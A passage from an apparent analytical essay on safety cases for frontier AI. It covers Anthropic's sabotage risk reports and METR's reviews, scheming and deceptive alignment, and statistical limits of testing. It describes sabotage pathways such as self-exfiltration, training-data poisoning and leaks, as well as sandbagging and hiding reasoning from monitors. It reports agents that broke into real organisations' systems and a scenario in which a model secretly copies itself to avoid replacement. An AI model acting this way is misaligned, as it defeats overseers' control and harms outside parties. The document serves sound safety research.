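| Doing safety research badly on purpose | Many simple actions | Strong | Weak |
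| Sabotaging selected safety research | A few complex actions | Moderate | Moderate |
| Planting flaws in code for later models to exploit | A few complex actions | Moderate | Moderate |
| Poisoning later models' training data | A moderate number of moderately complex actions | Strong | Moderate |
| Leaking the developer's secrets | A few simple actions | Moderate | Weak |
| Copying itself to an outside server and operating there | A few complex actions | Moderate | Strong |
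| Running unmonitored on the developer's own computers | A moderate number of complex actions | Moderate | Weak |
| Sabotaging research at other AI developers | Varies | Moderate | Moderate |
| Distorting decisions in major governments | Many moderately complex actions | Strong | Moderate |

Evidence about propensities is most reassuring for pathways that need repeated action in many contexts. A model without stable dangerous goals is unlikely to do its safety research badly week after week. But it might leak a file in one unusual conversation, and one leak could be enough. Anthropic considered leaks the least well controlled of the nine pathways, although it expected them to contribute much less to a catastrophe than more direct sabotage would.

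Each piece of evidence supports only a modest claim. For example, Anthropic put Opus 4 in 11 scenarios in which it found documents that seemed to reveal serious wrongdoing at a fictional AI company, and ran each scenario ten times. The model leaked nothing in any of the 110 runs. Even if the runs were independent, a model with a 2.7% chance of leaking in each run would have about a one in 20 chance of leaking nothing in all 110. Ten runs of one scenario are also much less informative than one run each of ten different scenarios.

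The list of nine pathways may be incomplete, a common problem with such lists. Anthropic claimed only that its evidence would also largely address any other pathway that posed a severe risk, not that the list was complete. This claim is more plausible than a claim of completeness, but it is still a prediction about pathways that nobody had described.

### Why three separate pillars did not work

Anthropic originally hoped for a simpler argument with three largely independent pillars. The capability pillar would show that the model could not commit catastrophic sabotage, the alignment pillar would show that it would never intend to, and the control pillar would show that the company would catch it if it tried. If each pillar had been strong enough on its own, the argument could have held even if any two had failed.

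Bowman says that without monitoring, current models can already do "a lot of quite scary things", so the capability pillar fails for simple forms of sabotage. The control pillar needed infrastructure that neither Anthropic nor, he believes, any other leading AI company had fully built. It also involved hard trade-offs over privacy and how quickly staff could respond.

He thinks the alignment pillar almost works. He is fairly convinced that current models have no hidden malign intentions, but he could not rule out that something in a particular context would make a model depart from its normal persona, the helpful character that training gives it. The model would then be misaligned for one transcript, and might get an opportunity to do damage in that time.

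Tests are poor at ruling out such departures because they are rare and nobody knows what triggers them. If a departure occurs in one conversation in 100,000, an audit of 3,000 conversations has about a 97% chance of missing it. Searching for likely triggers improves the odds of finding one. Anthropic used an AI auditor that tried several ways of setting up each scenario, but still expected to have missed some concerning behaviors.

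Anthropic argues that the remaining risk is low because, to cause a catastrophe, the model would have to depart from its persona just when it had a good opportunity and then exploit that opportunity skillfully, which is an unlikely coincidence. In the departures Anthropic saw, the model took its goals mostly from the immediate context, and its misbehavior was often cartoonish and not very competent. This argument is reasonable for Opus 4, but it is weaker for a model that is more competent during such departures, or that runs so many sessions that unlikely coincidences become common.

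### What the reviewers doubted

METR and an Anthropic team that stress-tests the company's alignment work reviewed the pilot report. Bowman and colleagues say both endorsed its assessment of the level of risk but doubted parts of its argument and evidence. After Anthropic revised the report, METR's final review listed three significant and nine minor issues, down from six and 17 in an earlier version. METR agreed with the claim about complex tasks and "mostly" agreed with the claims about hiding and goals.

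METR's main objection was that Opus 4 might not need written reasoning to conceal a bad motive. A model could learn in training not to mention the motive, or to recognize a test without reasoning about it, as a person recognizes a face. Anthropic's evidence that the model was bad at hiding complex plans would then be of little use in judging whether it could hide something simple. METR still considered this unlikely, given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited capabilities.

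During the review, Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. Training that penalizes a model for writing down harmful thoughts may teach it to stop writing them rather than to stop having them. The finding therefore undercut the inferences Anthropic had drawn in several places from the model's innocent-looking reasoning, though it did not show that Opus 4 was harmful. Anthropic revised parts of the report and changed how it trained later models.

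### The reports of 2026

Anthropic's later reports keep this approach and organize it into clearer hierarchies of claims. Early in the year, Anthropic again concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible, this time for Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) agreed in March but found several subclaims weak without more analysis and experiments. It said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

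New information soon complicated that reassurance. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems. In August, while preparing material for METR, Anthropic found transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a January incident involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a later scan of roughly 481 million transcripts found no further cases as serious.

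METR's March statement was about public use, so the January incident does not contradict it. But the incident shows that a serious event can go unnoticed for months, which weakens any inference from "no known incidents" to "no incidents". The wider scan restores some support for that inference, although it too depends on software and on Claude itself to detect the events that matter.

The incidents also have rival explanations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that one critic complained that Anthropic had told Congress the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration rather than as evidence of misaligned goals, and had later walked this back. Both explanations can be partly true. The misconfiguration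 explains how the models could reach real systems, but investigators would have to study the transcripts to learn whether a model noticed that the systems were real and what it did then.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview was also narrowed three days after its release in April. Anthropic clarified that some passages covered only risks from failures like those it had already identified in that model, not all future alignment risks. It added that outside attempts to defeat its monitoring had tested one key component rather than the whole system. Both clarifications limit what readers can infer about situations nobody has examined.

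Anthropic's arguments changed across the February and August editions of its general *Risk Report* (2026). The February edition begins its case about sabotage with prior expectations, including experience with earlier models and what training rewards, before turning to tests of the model itself. The August edition makes eight numbered claims about misalignment, which separate known misalignment from unknown, and pervasive misalignment from misalignment confined to particular contexts. Because of the last distinction, a separate claim covers the rare departures that worried Bowman. Anthropic also made the adequacy of its threat modeling a numbered claim, whereas the pilot had only a short passage on it.

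Anthropic raised its overall verdict from "very low" to "low" in August. METR published an outside assessment on October 20. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but the reviewers say that it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. Thezvi sums up the review as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low. This endorsement is less informative than METR's review of the pilot, for which METR could request further evidence and interview staff.

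### Drawing the argument in GSN

A GSN goal is true or false, but it can include a verdict that comes in degrees, such as "very low". "The risk of sabotage is very low" is true or false once the author has defined "very low". Part of the pilot report could be drawn like this, using the pathway for leaks.

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Top goal | The risk of catastrophic sabotage by Opus 4 is very low |
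| Context | What counts as sabotage, and the highest probability that counts as "very low" |
| Strategy | Argument over nine representative pathways |
| Goal about coverage | The evidence against the nine pathways also largely deals with any other severe pathway |
| Goal about leaks | Leaks by Opus 4 contribute very little to the risk of catastrophe |
| Goal about propensity | Opus 4 is unlikely to have dangerous goals that are stable across interactions |
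| Solutions | The alignment audit, the 110 leak tests and the monitoring records |
| Challenge | A harmful leak needs only one session, so a lack of stable goals does not rule it out |

The challenge would point at the arrow from the goal about leaks down to the goal about propensity, because it is an objection to the inference. The goal about leaks still stands, though with weaker support, because monitoring, security and the leak tests also support it.

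A drawing like this makes it easier to see that the context box needs a probability, which Anthropic has not supplied. Anthropic explained in the pilot report that its staff could not agree on a precise estimate because nobody understands the pathways well enough. Without a number, reviewers can't tell whether the top goal is true. Even so, a company that needed the risk to be "very low" would have had to mark the goal false in August 2026.

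The drawing would also have arrows from all nine pathway goals to the single goal about propensity. If that goal is wrong, all nine arguments become weaker, even though they look separate in the text.

### Whether separate lines of evidence add up

Safety engineers call an argument with several lines of support "multi-legged". Using several lines of evidence is like putting two independent brakes on a machine, because a flaw that ruins one may not affect another. Whether this works depends on how likely the lines are to fail together.

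Suppose there is a 10% chance that M is harmful. M takes three tests, each of which a harmless model always passes and a harmful model passes 20% of the time. If J is the chance that a harmful model passes all three, then after three passes the probability that M is harmful is

0.1J ÷ (0.1J + 0.9)

If the tests are independent, J is 0.2³, or 0.008, and the probability falls to about 0.09%. If a harmful model that passes one test always passes the others, J is 0.2 and the probability falls only to about 2.2%. The test results are the same in both cases, but the remaining risk differs by a factor of about 25.

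Real tests usually fall between these extremes. A harmful model might pass all three tests because of a common cause, such as recognizing that it is being tested. In the table, the model's chance of passing any single test stays at 20%, while the probability of the common cause varies.

| Chance that a common cause gets a harmful model through every test | Probability that M is harmful after three passes | The same after any number of passes, at least |
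|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09% | 0 |
| 1% | 0.19% | 0.11% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 2.2% | 2.2% |

With a 10% chance of a common cause, a hundred more tests of the same kind would make almost no difference. The company would do better to look for evidence unaffected by that cause.

Further evidence can reduce confidence even when it is favorable. Bev Littlewood and David Wright showed this in 2007 with a probabilistic model of a two-legged argument for a safety system, building on earlier work by Robin Bloomfield and Littlewood. One leg came from testing the system and the other from verifying its software. In a fairly plausible example, adding the second leg cut the remaining doubt to a third. But under other assumptions, adding an entirely favorable second leg left less confidence than the first leg alone.

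This can happen when a result is so good that it suggests the test is broken. Suppose that, when the alarm software works, a harmless M triggers an alarm in 50% of test batches and a harmful M triggers one in 90%. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that the software is broken and never reports anything. If the chance that M is harmful starts at 10%, one clean batch lowers it to 3.7% and a second lowers it to 3.6%. A third raises it to 5.0%, because the chance that the software is broken has by then risen to about 50%.

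The August risk report depends on this kind of combination. Anthropic's claim that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" has four lines of support. The alignment assessment and experience with earlier models each make such misalignment "unlikely". Experience with deliberately adversarial training, and an examination of the training the models actually received, each make it "somewhat unlikely".

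To see what independence would add, suppose that "unlikely" means 10% and "somewhat unlikely" means 30% (illustrative numbers, not Anthropic's), and that each line alone would lower an even chance to its corresponding figure. If the four lines are independent, together they lower the chance to about 0.2%. If all four depend on the same assumption and fail together, the chance stays near 10%. Only the lower figure is fairly described as "very unlikely".

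The lines of evidence seem to overlap. In the pilot report, Anthropic argued that the audit was trustworthy partly because the model was bad at hiding things, and that the evidence on hiding was trustworthy partly because the model was unreliable at complex tasks. A more capable model would weaken all three arguments at once. Anthropic acknowledged that capability, alignment and safeguards were all "load-bearing", meaning that a substantial change in any of them could substantially increase the risk. Bowman also mentions a more mundane dependency, a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking and that turned out to matter in two or three of the pathways.

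Varied evidence is still much better than repeated evidence of the same kind. Monitoring records from real work could expose a model that behaves well only in artificial tests, and evidence about how a model was trained does not depend on what the model believes about its situation. But the author has to argue that the sources are independent and can't infer it from the number of headings in the report.

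### How much support is enough

Those who want deductive steps object that this approach never specifies how much support is enough. The pilot report lists one "moderate" safeguard against leaks and several "weak" ones, and Anthropic still judged the overall risk to be very low. No rule connects those ratings to that conclusion, so another author could give the same ratings and conclude that the risk was moderate, without either having made an identifiable mistake. Bloomfield and Rushby would say that the step hides a premise, perhaps "these safeguards together are sufficient", which the author should state and defend.

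METR made a similar complaint, though it agreed with the verdict. It asked Anthropic to identify which evidence was critical, so that readers would know which findings would have changed the conclusion. Bowman and colleagues chose the title "risk report" partly because they were describing the existing level of risk, not arguing that it met a predetermined level. That is honest, but a company deciding whether to use M still has to compare the risk with some standard.

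Defenders can reply that deductive arguments also rest on a judgment that the evidence for each premise is good enough. Expressing confidence as a number might not help much either. Diemert and colleagues describe an attempt by Graydon and Holloway to reproduce published examples of methods for calculating confidence, which mostly failed or gave implausible results.

They can also point out that Anthropic listed in advance what could overturn its conclusions. The pilot report would need further investigation if a new method let a model fail less than half as often as Opus 4 on any of the sabotage tests and the improvement seemed real. It would also need this if fewer than 25 technical staff could see what a model was doing in a setting where one of the pathways clearly applied. Anthropic applied its conditions to its newer models and found that the report covered Opus 4.1 but not Sonnet 4.5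 or Haiku 4.5.

Such conditions answer part of the objection, since reviewers can use them to decide when to reopen the argument, but they don't explain why the original evidence was enough. To explain that, the author has to commit to a tolerable level of risk and estimate how likely a harmful model would be to produce the same evidence, including the chance that all the lines of evidence fail together.

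Developers can measure part of this by training models to be harmful and seeing how many their audits miss. Both exercises in the pilot report took this approach, but METR thought the planted behaviors were too broad and easily triggered to show whether an audit would catch rarer or subtler ones. Anthropic later tested its audits again with three models trained to sabotage the company overtly, for example by deleting data. Overt saboteurs are presumably easier to catch than careful ones, so the share that an audit misses is at best a lower limit on the share of careful saboteurs it would miss.

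## The view that a claim about dispositions should not carry the safety argument

On the third view, a safety case may include evidence that M does not pursue harmful objectives, but its top goal should hold even if that claim is false. Similarly, a bank that requires two people to open its vault may check their references, but the money is fairly safe even if one of the references is wrong. People who take this view don't need to settle whether the support for the claim should be deductive or defeasible, because they think the support is too weak either way, at least for now.

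### Scheming as one factor in a product

An early version of the view comes from Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*. They define scheming as covertly and strategically pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. They write the risk from it as a product of three probabilities, in which the vertical bar means "given that":

P(scheming AI causes an unacceptable outcome) = P(AI can scheme) × P(AI will scheme | AI can scheme) × P(AI causes an unacceptable outcome | AI will scheme)

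The first factor concerns capability, including whether the system can reason about its own situation and conceal what it is doing. The second concerns disposition, and is the probability that a system able to scheme will do so at some point from training through deployment. A low value therefore amounts to confidence in the universal reading for covert misconduct. The third depends on how much harm the system could do and how well the safeguards around it work.

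Balesni and colleagues write that the core of a safety case could be an argument that the system can't scheme, that it couldn't cause an unacceptable outcome even without safeguards, or that the safeguards would stop it if it tried. They allow arguments that the system has little disposition to scheme only as additional support. In 2024, they saw little agreement on how to make a strong argument of that kind, or on whether anyone could.

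A developer can limit the risk without a claim about the model's dispositions. No probability in the formula is greater than 1, so the product can't be greater than the third factor. Showing that the third factor is small therefore limits the whole risk, whatever the model is disposed to do.

The worked example, with invented figures, is an agent that prepares training data for other models inside an AI company and might tamper with that data. Tests suggest that the agent can reason its way to scheming, so the first argument fails. When testers tell it to tamper with data in a simulation, it succeeds about half the time, so the second argument fails too. The developer then adds safeguards, and testers acting as a scheming agent succeed at most 0.75% of the time. To get the risk that low without safeguards, the developer would have to show that the probability of scheming is at most 1.5%,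 since half of 1.5% is 0.75%.

The example also includes some evidence about disposition, although such tests rest on assumptions of their own. The agent behaves safely in 99.9% of 1,000 scenarios designed to tempt it, and the outline of the safety case puts its rate of misbehavior across those scenarios at no more than 0.1%. A developer who wanted to apply that figure more widely would have to allow for luck. An agent with a true rate of 0.47% would still have about a 5% chance of misbehaving at most once in 1,000 independent scenarios. A rate per scenario is also not the probability that the agent will ever scheme, which could be close to 1 over a long deployment. Ignoring luck or confusing these two probabilities would not affect the 0.75%, because that figure already assumes that the agent schemes.

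The formula covers only scheming. The careless version of M, which deletes safety records when the disk fills up, has no hidden goal, so it could do a lot of damage without increasing this product. A full safety case would need a separate argument about accidents and about harm that a model does openly.

### What has changed since 2024

Arguments from inability have become harder to make. When Balesni and colleagues wrote, developers relied mainly on such arguments, and the best publicly known agents could handle tasks that take a person up to about 30 minutes. They imagined that by early 2026 an agent might do six to eight hours of a research engineer's work, and in their example both inability arguments have already failed. In 2025, Bowman thought the capability argument no longer covered simple forms of sabotage. As the first factor approaches 1, the developer has to rely more on the other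 two.

The debate-based sketch and Anthropic's risk reports both use claims about dispositions as more than additional support. OpenAI is more cautious about relying on such claims in training than in deployment. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that during research the company "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" and therefore depends heavily on restricting what models can do and reach. As models gain wider access in deployment, alignment and controls on the surrounding system become more important.

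One reason for this shift is that a developer knows more about a model by the time it is ready for use. OpenAI gives a similar reason when it describes alignment as less certain during training. But a model working on a customer's computer also can't be isolated the way a model in training can. The safety argument may therefore have to rely more on the claim about the model's disposition in deployment, even if the evidence for that claim has hardly improved.

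A safety case for a highly capable system might need more than a true claim about its disposition. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from December. They propose that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to cross a defined capability threshold. For the first threshold, they want the criteria to focus on how well people can monitor the models, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as capability increases. This is a problem for relying on safeguards instead of claims about disposition, because the safeguards weaken as those claims become more important.

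### Deceptive alignment as a hazard to control

The second version comes from safety engineering. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, complain that safety cases for AI tend to start from a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. Engineers, by contrast, consider an aircraft engine safe because of decisions made throughout its development, and tests such as simulated bird strikes are only one part of the argument. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to track hazards throughout a model's life, from decisions about training data to monitoring after release. Their complaint is less fair to Balesni and colleagues, who wrote that their arguments should apply before deployment as well, though their example concentrates on tests and safeguards for a model that already exists.

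Feakins and colleagues take three definitions from safety engineering. A hazard is a potential source of harm, a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm, and a risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Engineers first try to eliminate a hazard. If they can't, they make harm less likely or less severe, and someone responsible decides whether to accept the risk that remains. In the United Kingdom, the usual standard is "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets that person stop when the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

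Their GSN example applies this approach to deceptive alignment, which usually means that a model behaves well in training because doing so serves goals its developer did not intend. The example is a pattern for others to fill in, not an argument about a real system. The table follows the deceptive alignment branch from the top.

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Top goal | The frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact in its operational context |
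| Context | What counts as catastrophic, such as large-scale and irreversible physical damage, and where the system operates, such as in transport infrastructure or through a public interface |
| Strategy | Argument about identified hazardous events, including weapons-related output and deceptive alignment |
| Goal | The risk of deceptive alignment is sufficiently controlled |
| Context | One of two published definitions of deceptive alignment, for the author to choose |
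| Strategy | Argument over risk controls through the system's life |
| Three sub-goals | Developers have put sufficient controls in place during development, at deployment and after deployment |
| Examples of lower goals | Training made the model's written reasoning more faithful; study of its internals improved understanding of its situational awareness; oversight by another model limited deceptive behavior; monitoring after deployment detects unfaithful reasoning |
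| Solutions | Results of training, interpretability research and monitoring, with "X%" in place of each figure |

No box in this argument contains the claim that the model is not deceptively aligned. The top goal could be true of a deceptively aligned model if the controls worked. Deceptive alignment appears in the list of hazardous events and in a definition, and the argument is then about what the developer has done to control it.

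Claims about the model's tendencies still appear near the bottom of the argument. "Oversight limited deceptive behavior" and "training made the reasoning more faithful" both describe changes in those tendencies. A change alone can't establish that a risk is sufficiently controlled, because a 90% reduction might lower a rate from 10% to 1% or from 50% to 5%. The argument also needs the starting level and the level that the company will tolerate.

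Feakins and colleagues' discussion of the risk that remains after controls gives an example of the difficulty. They say that 2025 work by OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research reduced the risk of scheming from over 10% to under 1%, and suggest that the developer might accept the remaining risk. If those percentages are rates in tests, accepting the remaining risk means assuming that the model behaves about as well in use.

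By their own definitions, deceptive alignment is also a hazard rather than a hazardous event, because it is a lasting property of a model and the event would be the model acting on it. This difference changes what a probability means. If one engine in 100,000 fails in a year, an airline with a large fleet can expect an occasional failure and prepare for it. A 1% probability that M is deceptively aligned is different because copies of M share the same weights. Most likely no copy is deceptively aligned, but if one is, they probably all are, and the controls have to cope with every copy all year.

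The argument also depends on the list of hazardous events, which in the example ends in "etc". Feakins and colleagues attach to it a claim of confidence that the list is complete and relevant. Anyone writing a real safety case would have to support that claim, as with any such list.

### Restating the goal about M

The company can apply the same idea to "M does not pursue harmful objectives" by replacing it with a claim about outcomes in a bounded setting:

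*For the next 12 months, while M works only inside the company's research network, the probability that its actions cause a loss of more than $1 million or alter any outside system is at most 1%.*

The context elements would identify the network, the version of M, the tasks it may do and the losses that count.

Judging this goal doesn't require deciding what an objective is, or whether a harmful step toward a harmless end counts. The attack on Hugging Face would count against a goal like this regardless of the agents' objectives. The goal also covers the careless version of M. The restrained version, which has a harmful objective but never acts on it under monitoring, would satisfy the goal for as long as monitoring covered everything it did. That is the right result for a company deciding whether to use M this year.

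Many of the sub-goals now concern things that people built, such as the network and the limits on M's access. The company may also need to know less about M. Suppose each attempt by M to cause this kind of harm has a 0.75% chance of success. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds in the year is about 7% if M makes ten independent attempts and about 53% if it makes a hundred, so the company would need to know how often M is likely to try, which is a question about propensity. But if the company notices every failed attempt and stops using M after the first, the chance of a success is at most 0.75%, however strongly M is inclined to try.

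The outline by Balesni and colleagues includes a premise of this sort, that the developer will shut the agent down immediately if it catches the agent tampering. This replaces a premise about the model with one about the company, which is easier to examine, but Barrett and colleagues' doubt about executives under pressure applies to it.

### What the claim about outcomes still assumes

"M can't cause serious harm in this setting" is itself a counterfactual claim, because it describes what would happen if M tried, much as Harding and Sharadin define what a model can do. No list of past successes by the safeguards entails it. Balesni and colleagues identify four assumptions behind the usual evidence for inability:

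- The developer has identified every capability that could lead to the harm.
- The tests cover all of those capabilities, or poor results on the existing tests reliably predict poor results on the missing ones.
- The test tasks are realistic enough to predict performance in use.
- The testers have brought out something close to the best that the model can do.

They know of no agreed procedure for ensuring the first. The fourth requires that the model isn't deliberately underperforming, which is a claim about what it tends to do. An argument designed to avoid relying on M's disposition can therefore still depend on it a few levels down. The developer could try to show that the model is unable to underperform deliberately, but Balesni and colleagues point out that this would be circular when the test is for the capabilities that underperforming requires. They also suggest monitoring the model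 for signs of deliberate underperformance, or training it on examples of good performance before testing it.

Even so, claims about ability and safeguards are easier to test than claims about disposition. Testers can tell M to attempt something harmful in a simulation and count how often it succeeds, as in the data example, but this doesn't show whether M would make the attempt on its own. The advantage shrinks as models improve, because the result is reassuring only if the testers are better than M at getting around the safeguards. Balesni and colleagues know of no reliable way to demonstrate that the testers are better.

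Claims about the surrounding system need evidence too, and the incidents of 2026 showed that some of them were false. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the July attack by OpenAI's test agents reached Hugging Face's production infrastructure. Anthropic's models also broke into real organizations' systems. InfoCom describes a further incident, in which an OpenAI agent gained access to a public chatbot during a training task. A safety case for any of these exercises might well have included the goal "Test agents can't reach outside systems", and each incident would have rebutted it. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face attack that it should not rely on isolation alone to contain highly capable models.

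Once the agents could reach real systems, the damage depended largely on what they were disposed to do. Agents that stopped as soon as they realized they were outside the exercise would have done far less damage. This is a good reason to keep evidence about disposition in the safety case, just as the bank still checks references.

The model's disposition also affects how often the safeguards fail. An agent with no reason to leave its environment could work there for years without finding a gap that an agent looking for a way out would find in a day. Safeguards that have always contained well-behaved agents are therefore only weakly shown to contain a badly behaved one. This is why the third factor in the formula is the probability of harm given that the system is scheming. A developer can't estimate that probability from ordinary use.

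Some outcomes are almost as hard to recognize as objectives. For example, Balesni and colleagues list an AI system significantly delaying progress in safety research as an unacceptable outcome. If M's experiments keep producing nothing useful, the company may not be able to tell whether it has suffered a loss or whether M caused it. A goal about outcomes works best for harm that somebody would notice and could trace to M, such as deleted records or changes to an outside system.

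### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

A safety case that covers only deployment would come too late for harm that happens during training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company acknowledges that matching the rigor of aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because unexpected complexity emerges at each new level of capability. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only this kind of training and not the later use of a model inside or outside the company.

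The safety case would have to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. OpenAI calls alignment training the first line of defense. Developers would review training tasks, by hand and with AI agents, so that training does not reward cheating, and they would penalize attempts to exploit the test environment. They would also track whether the model recognizes that it is being tested, and set thresholds that block further progress.

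Most of these measures would support goals about the training process, such as "The training tasks do not reward cheating". Engineers can check such a goal by inspecting the tasks, but M could still have picked up a harmful tendency that nobody meant to reward. The exception is the threshold for recognizing tests, which concerns a measured tendency of the model itself.

The proposal seems to use evidence about disposition mainly to decide whether to stop a training run. Good results don't allow the developer to drop containment or monitoring. OpenAI had already used such evidence this way when it held back its largest planned run in August. Evidence can be useful for this purpose even if it is too weak to support a claim that the whole safety argument depends on, since the other protections remain if a harmful model passes the tests. But the tests add little protection against a model that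 can pass them while hiding what it would do elsewhere.

OpenAI also wants a colleague to write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument and independently estimates the risk, 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The team responsible for the run would have to respond. Senior leaders would then review the safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. If someone later found a problem that might invalidate the safety case, such as a new security vulnerability, the company would start a plan to pause every affected run. In GSN terms, an unresolved defeater would then have a practical consequence as well as being marked on a diagram. The same rule ought to apply to discoveries about the model, such as that its training had rewarded it for concealing mistakes.

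By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and was requiring stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training. At each stage, it assesses whether its combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. To do this, it must estimate how likely the protections are to fail together, which is most likely if the model is disposed to look for ways around them.

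## Whether behavior in tested situations shows behavior in unseen ones

Whichever of the three views a company takes, it can observe M in only a small part of the situations M will meet. How well the results apply to the rest depends on how testers chose the situations and on whether M behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

### When the tests are a fair sample

In the most favorable case, M can't tell tests from real work, and testers draw situations at random from the deployment distribution (the situations M encounters in use, weighted by how often each occurs). If M's true rate of violations is p and the tests are independent, the probability that n tests show no violations is (1 − p)ⁿ.

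The company wants to know the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result. By convention, it rejects any rate that would have produced such a result less than 5% of the time. The limit is therefore the value of p for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n clean tests, the company can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. (This is not the same as a 95% probability that the rate is below 3/n, which would depend on what the company believed before testing.)

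| Clean tests | Upper limit on the rate | Violations that the limit allows in 10 million actions | Chance of missing a behavior with a rate of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 30,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 3,000 | 37% |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 300 | 0.005% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 10 | Practically zero |

The 10,000 tests are therefore compatible with thousands of violations a year. For a 99% chance of a year without violations, M's violation rate would have to be below one in a billion. Showing this by random testing would take 3 billion tests without a violation, equal to 300 years of M's work.

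The n in the formula counts independent trials, which may be far fewer than the actions M takes. Suppose M works in sessions of 200 actions, and anything that makes a session go wrong affects the whole session. Then 10,000 actions are only 50 trials, and the company can conclude only that fewer than about 6% of sessions go wrong.

Random sampling also produces mostly routine situations. If M comes across a password in one action in 100,000, 10,000 random tests have only about a 10% chance of including such a case. Testers could instead build 3,000 situations that each contain a password. If M behaves well in all of them, its rate of misuse when it finds a password is probably below one in 1,000, in which case password misuse adds at most one in 100 million to the overall rate. This is much more efficient than random sampling, but the author has to know how often passwords turn up, and the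 constructed situations have to resemble the real ones.

### Forecasting failures too rare to appear

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each prompt will produce a given behavior. This gives more information than an ordinary test, which runs the model once on a prompt and records whether it misbehaved. The estimate can be informative even if the behavior never appears. Jones and colleagues found that the largest of these probabilities grows in a regular way with the number of prompts, so a developer can extrapolate from a small sample.

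Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a one in 100 million (10⁻⁸) chance of making M reveal a password, and the worst of 1,000 has a one in a million (10⁻⁶) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If it shrinks by another quarter with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the worst of a million prompts has about a one in 340 chance. M takes a million actions in about five weeks of work. M would almost certainly pass all 1,000 tests, but the company can still forecast that the risk will be much higher in use.

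Jones and colleagues report useful forecasts for up to about a thousand times as many prompts as they sampled. The method still needs prompts that represent real use, and a tester has to decide which behavior to look for. It also relies on the worst prompts following the same trend as the rest. Results from ordinary prompts may not reveal a rare input that causes failure, such as the 40-character string in the earlier example.

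### Testing the model that will do the work

Testers rarely have a fair sample. M may not be in use yet, and they may choose scenarios because the answers are easy to score. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, examine an extreme case, in which testers describe a situation to a language model and ask what it would do. Anyone who infers from the answers that an AI agent is safe makes two assumptions:

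- **Scaffold-generalization.** The model's answers match what it does when it acts through a scaffold, the software that feeds it information, carries out its commands and stores its notes.
- **Situation-generalization.** Its behavior carries over, with enough confidence, across the relevant real-world situations.

One of their examples shows how strong the first assumption is. In a questionnaire, the model reads that a safer version will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and it is asked whether it will. An agent in the same position would receive a stream of office data. It would learn about the replacement from a cheerful email, among messages about lunch and a fire safety policy, and the means of copying itself would be in a file browser. Nobody would mention copying or ask the agent to choose.

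Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite experiments by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which models usually refused harmful requests in conversation but often carried them out as agents, even without jailbreaks. Kumar and colleagues found much the same with agents that operate a web browser. MacDiarmid and colleagues applied standard training on human feedback to a misaligned model, which then behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks.

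Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that this evidence is preliminary. The first two experiments concern harm that a user asks for, not a harmful objective of the model's own. Some of their other evidence concerns capability, such as a simple scaffold that raised a model's success rate on a number puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%. But the experiments show that a model can answer well in a chat window and still behave badly at work, so an author who relies on such answers needs evidence that M's good answers go together with good conduct at work.

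The company can largely avoid the first assumption by testing M with the tools, memory and permissions it will have in use, and testing again when any of these change. That leaves the second assumption, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young compare with judging that a car is safe after a few test drives. That judgment is reasonable because the car will behave much the same on other roads. They see no comparable reason to expect an AI agent to behave similarly across tasks, and a few serious lapses can make a system unsafe.

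They suggest checking the tests on models deliberately trained to misbehave, as Anthropic did with its audits. But they note that catching these models wouldn't show that the tests can catch a model that pretends to be aligned.

### What a tempting scenario assumes

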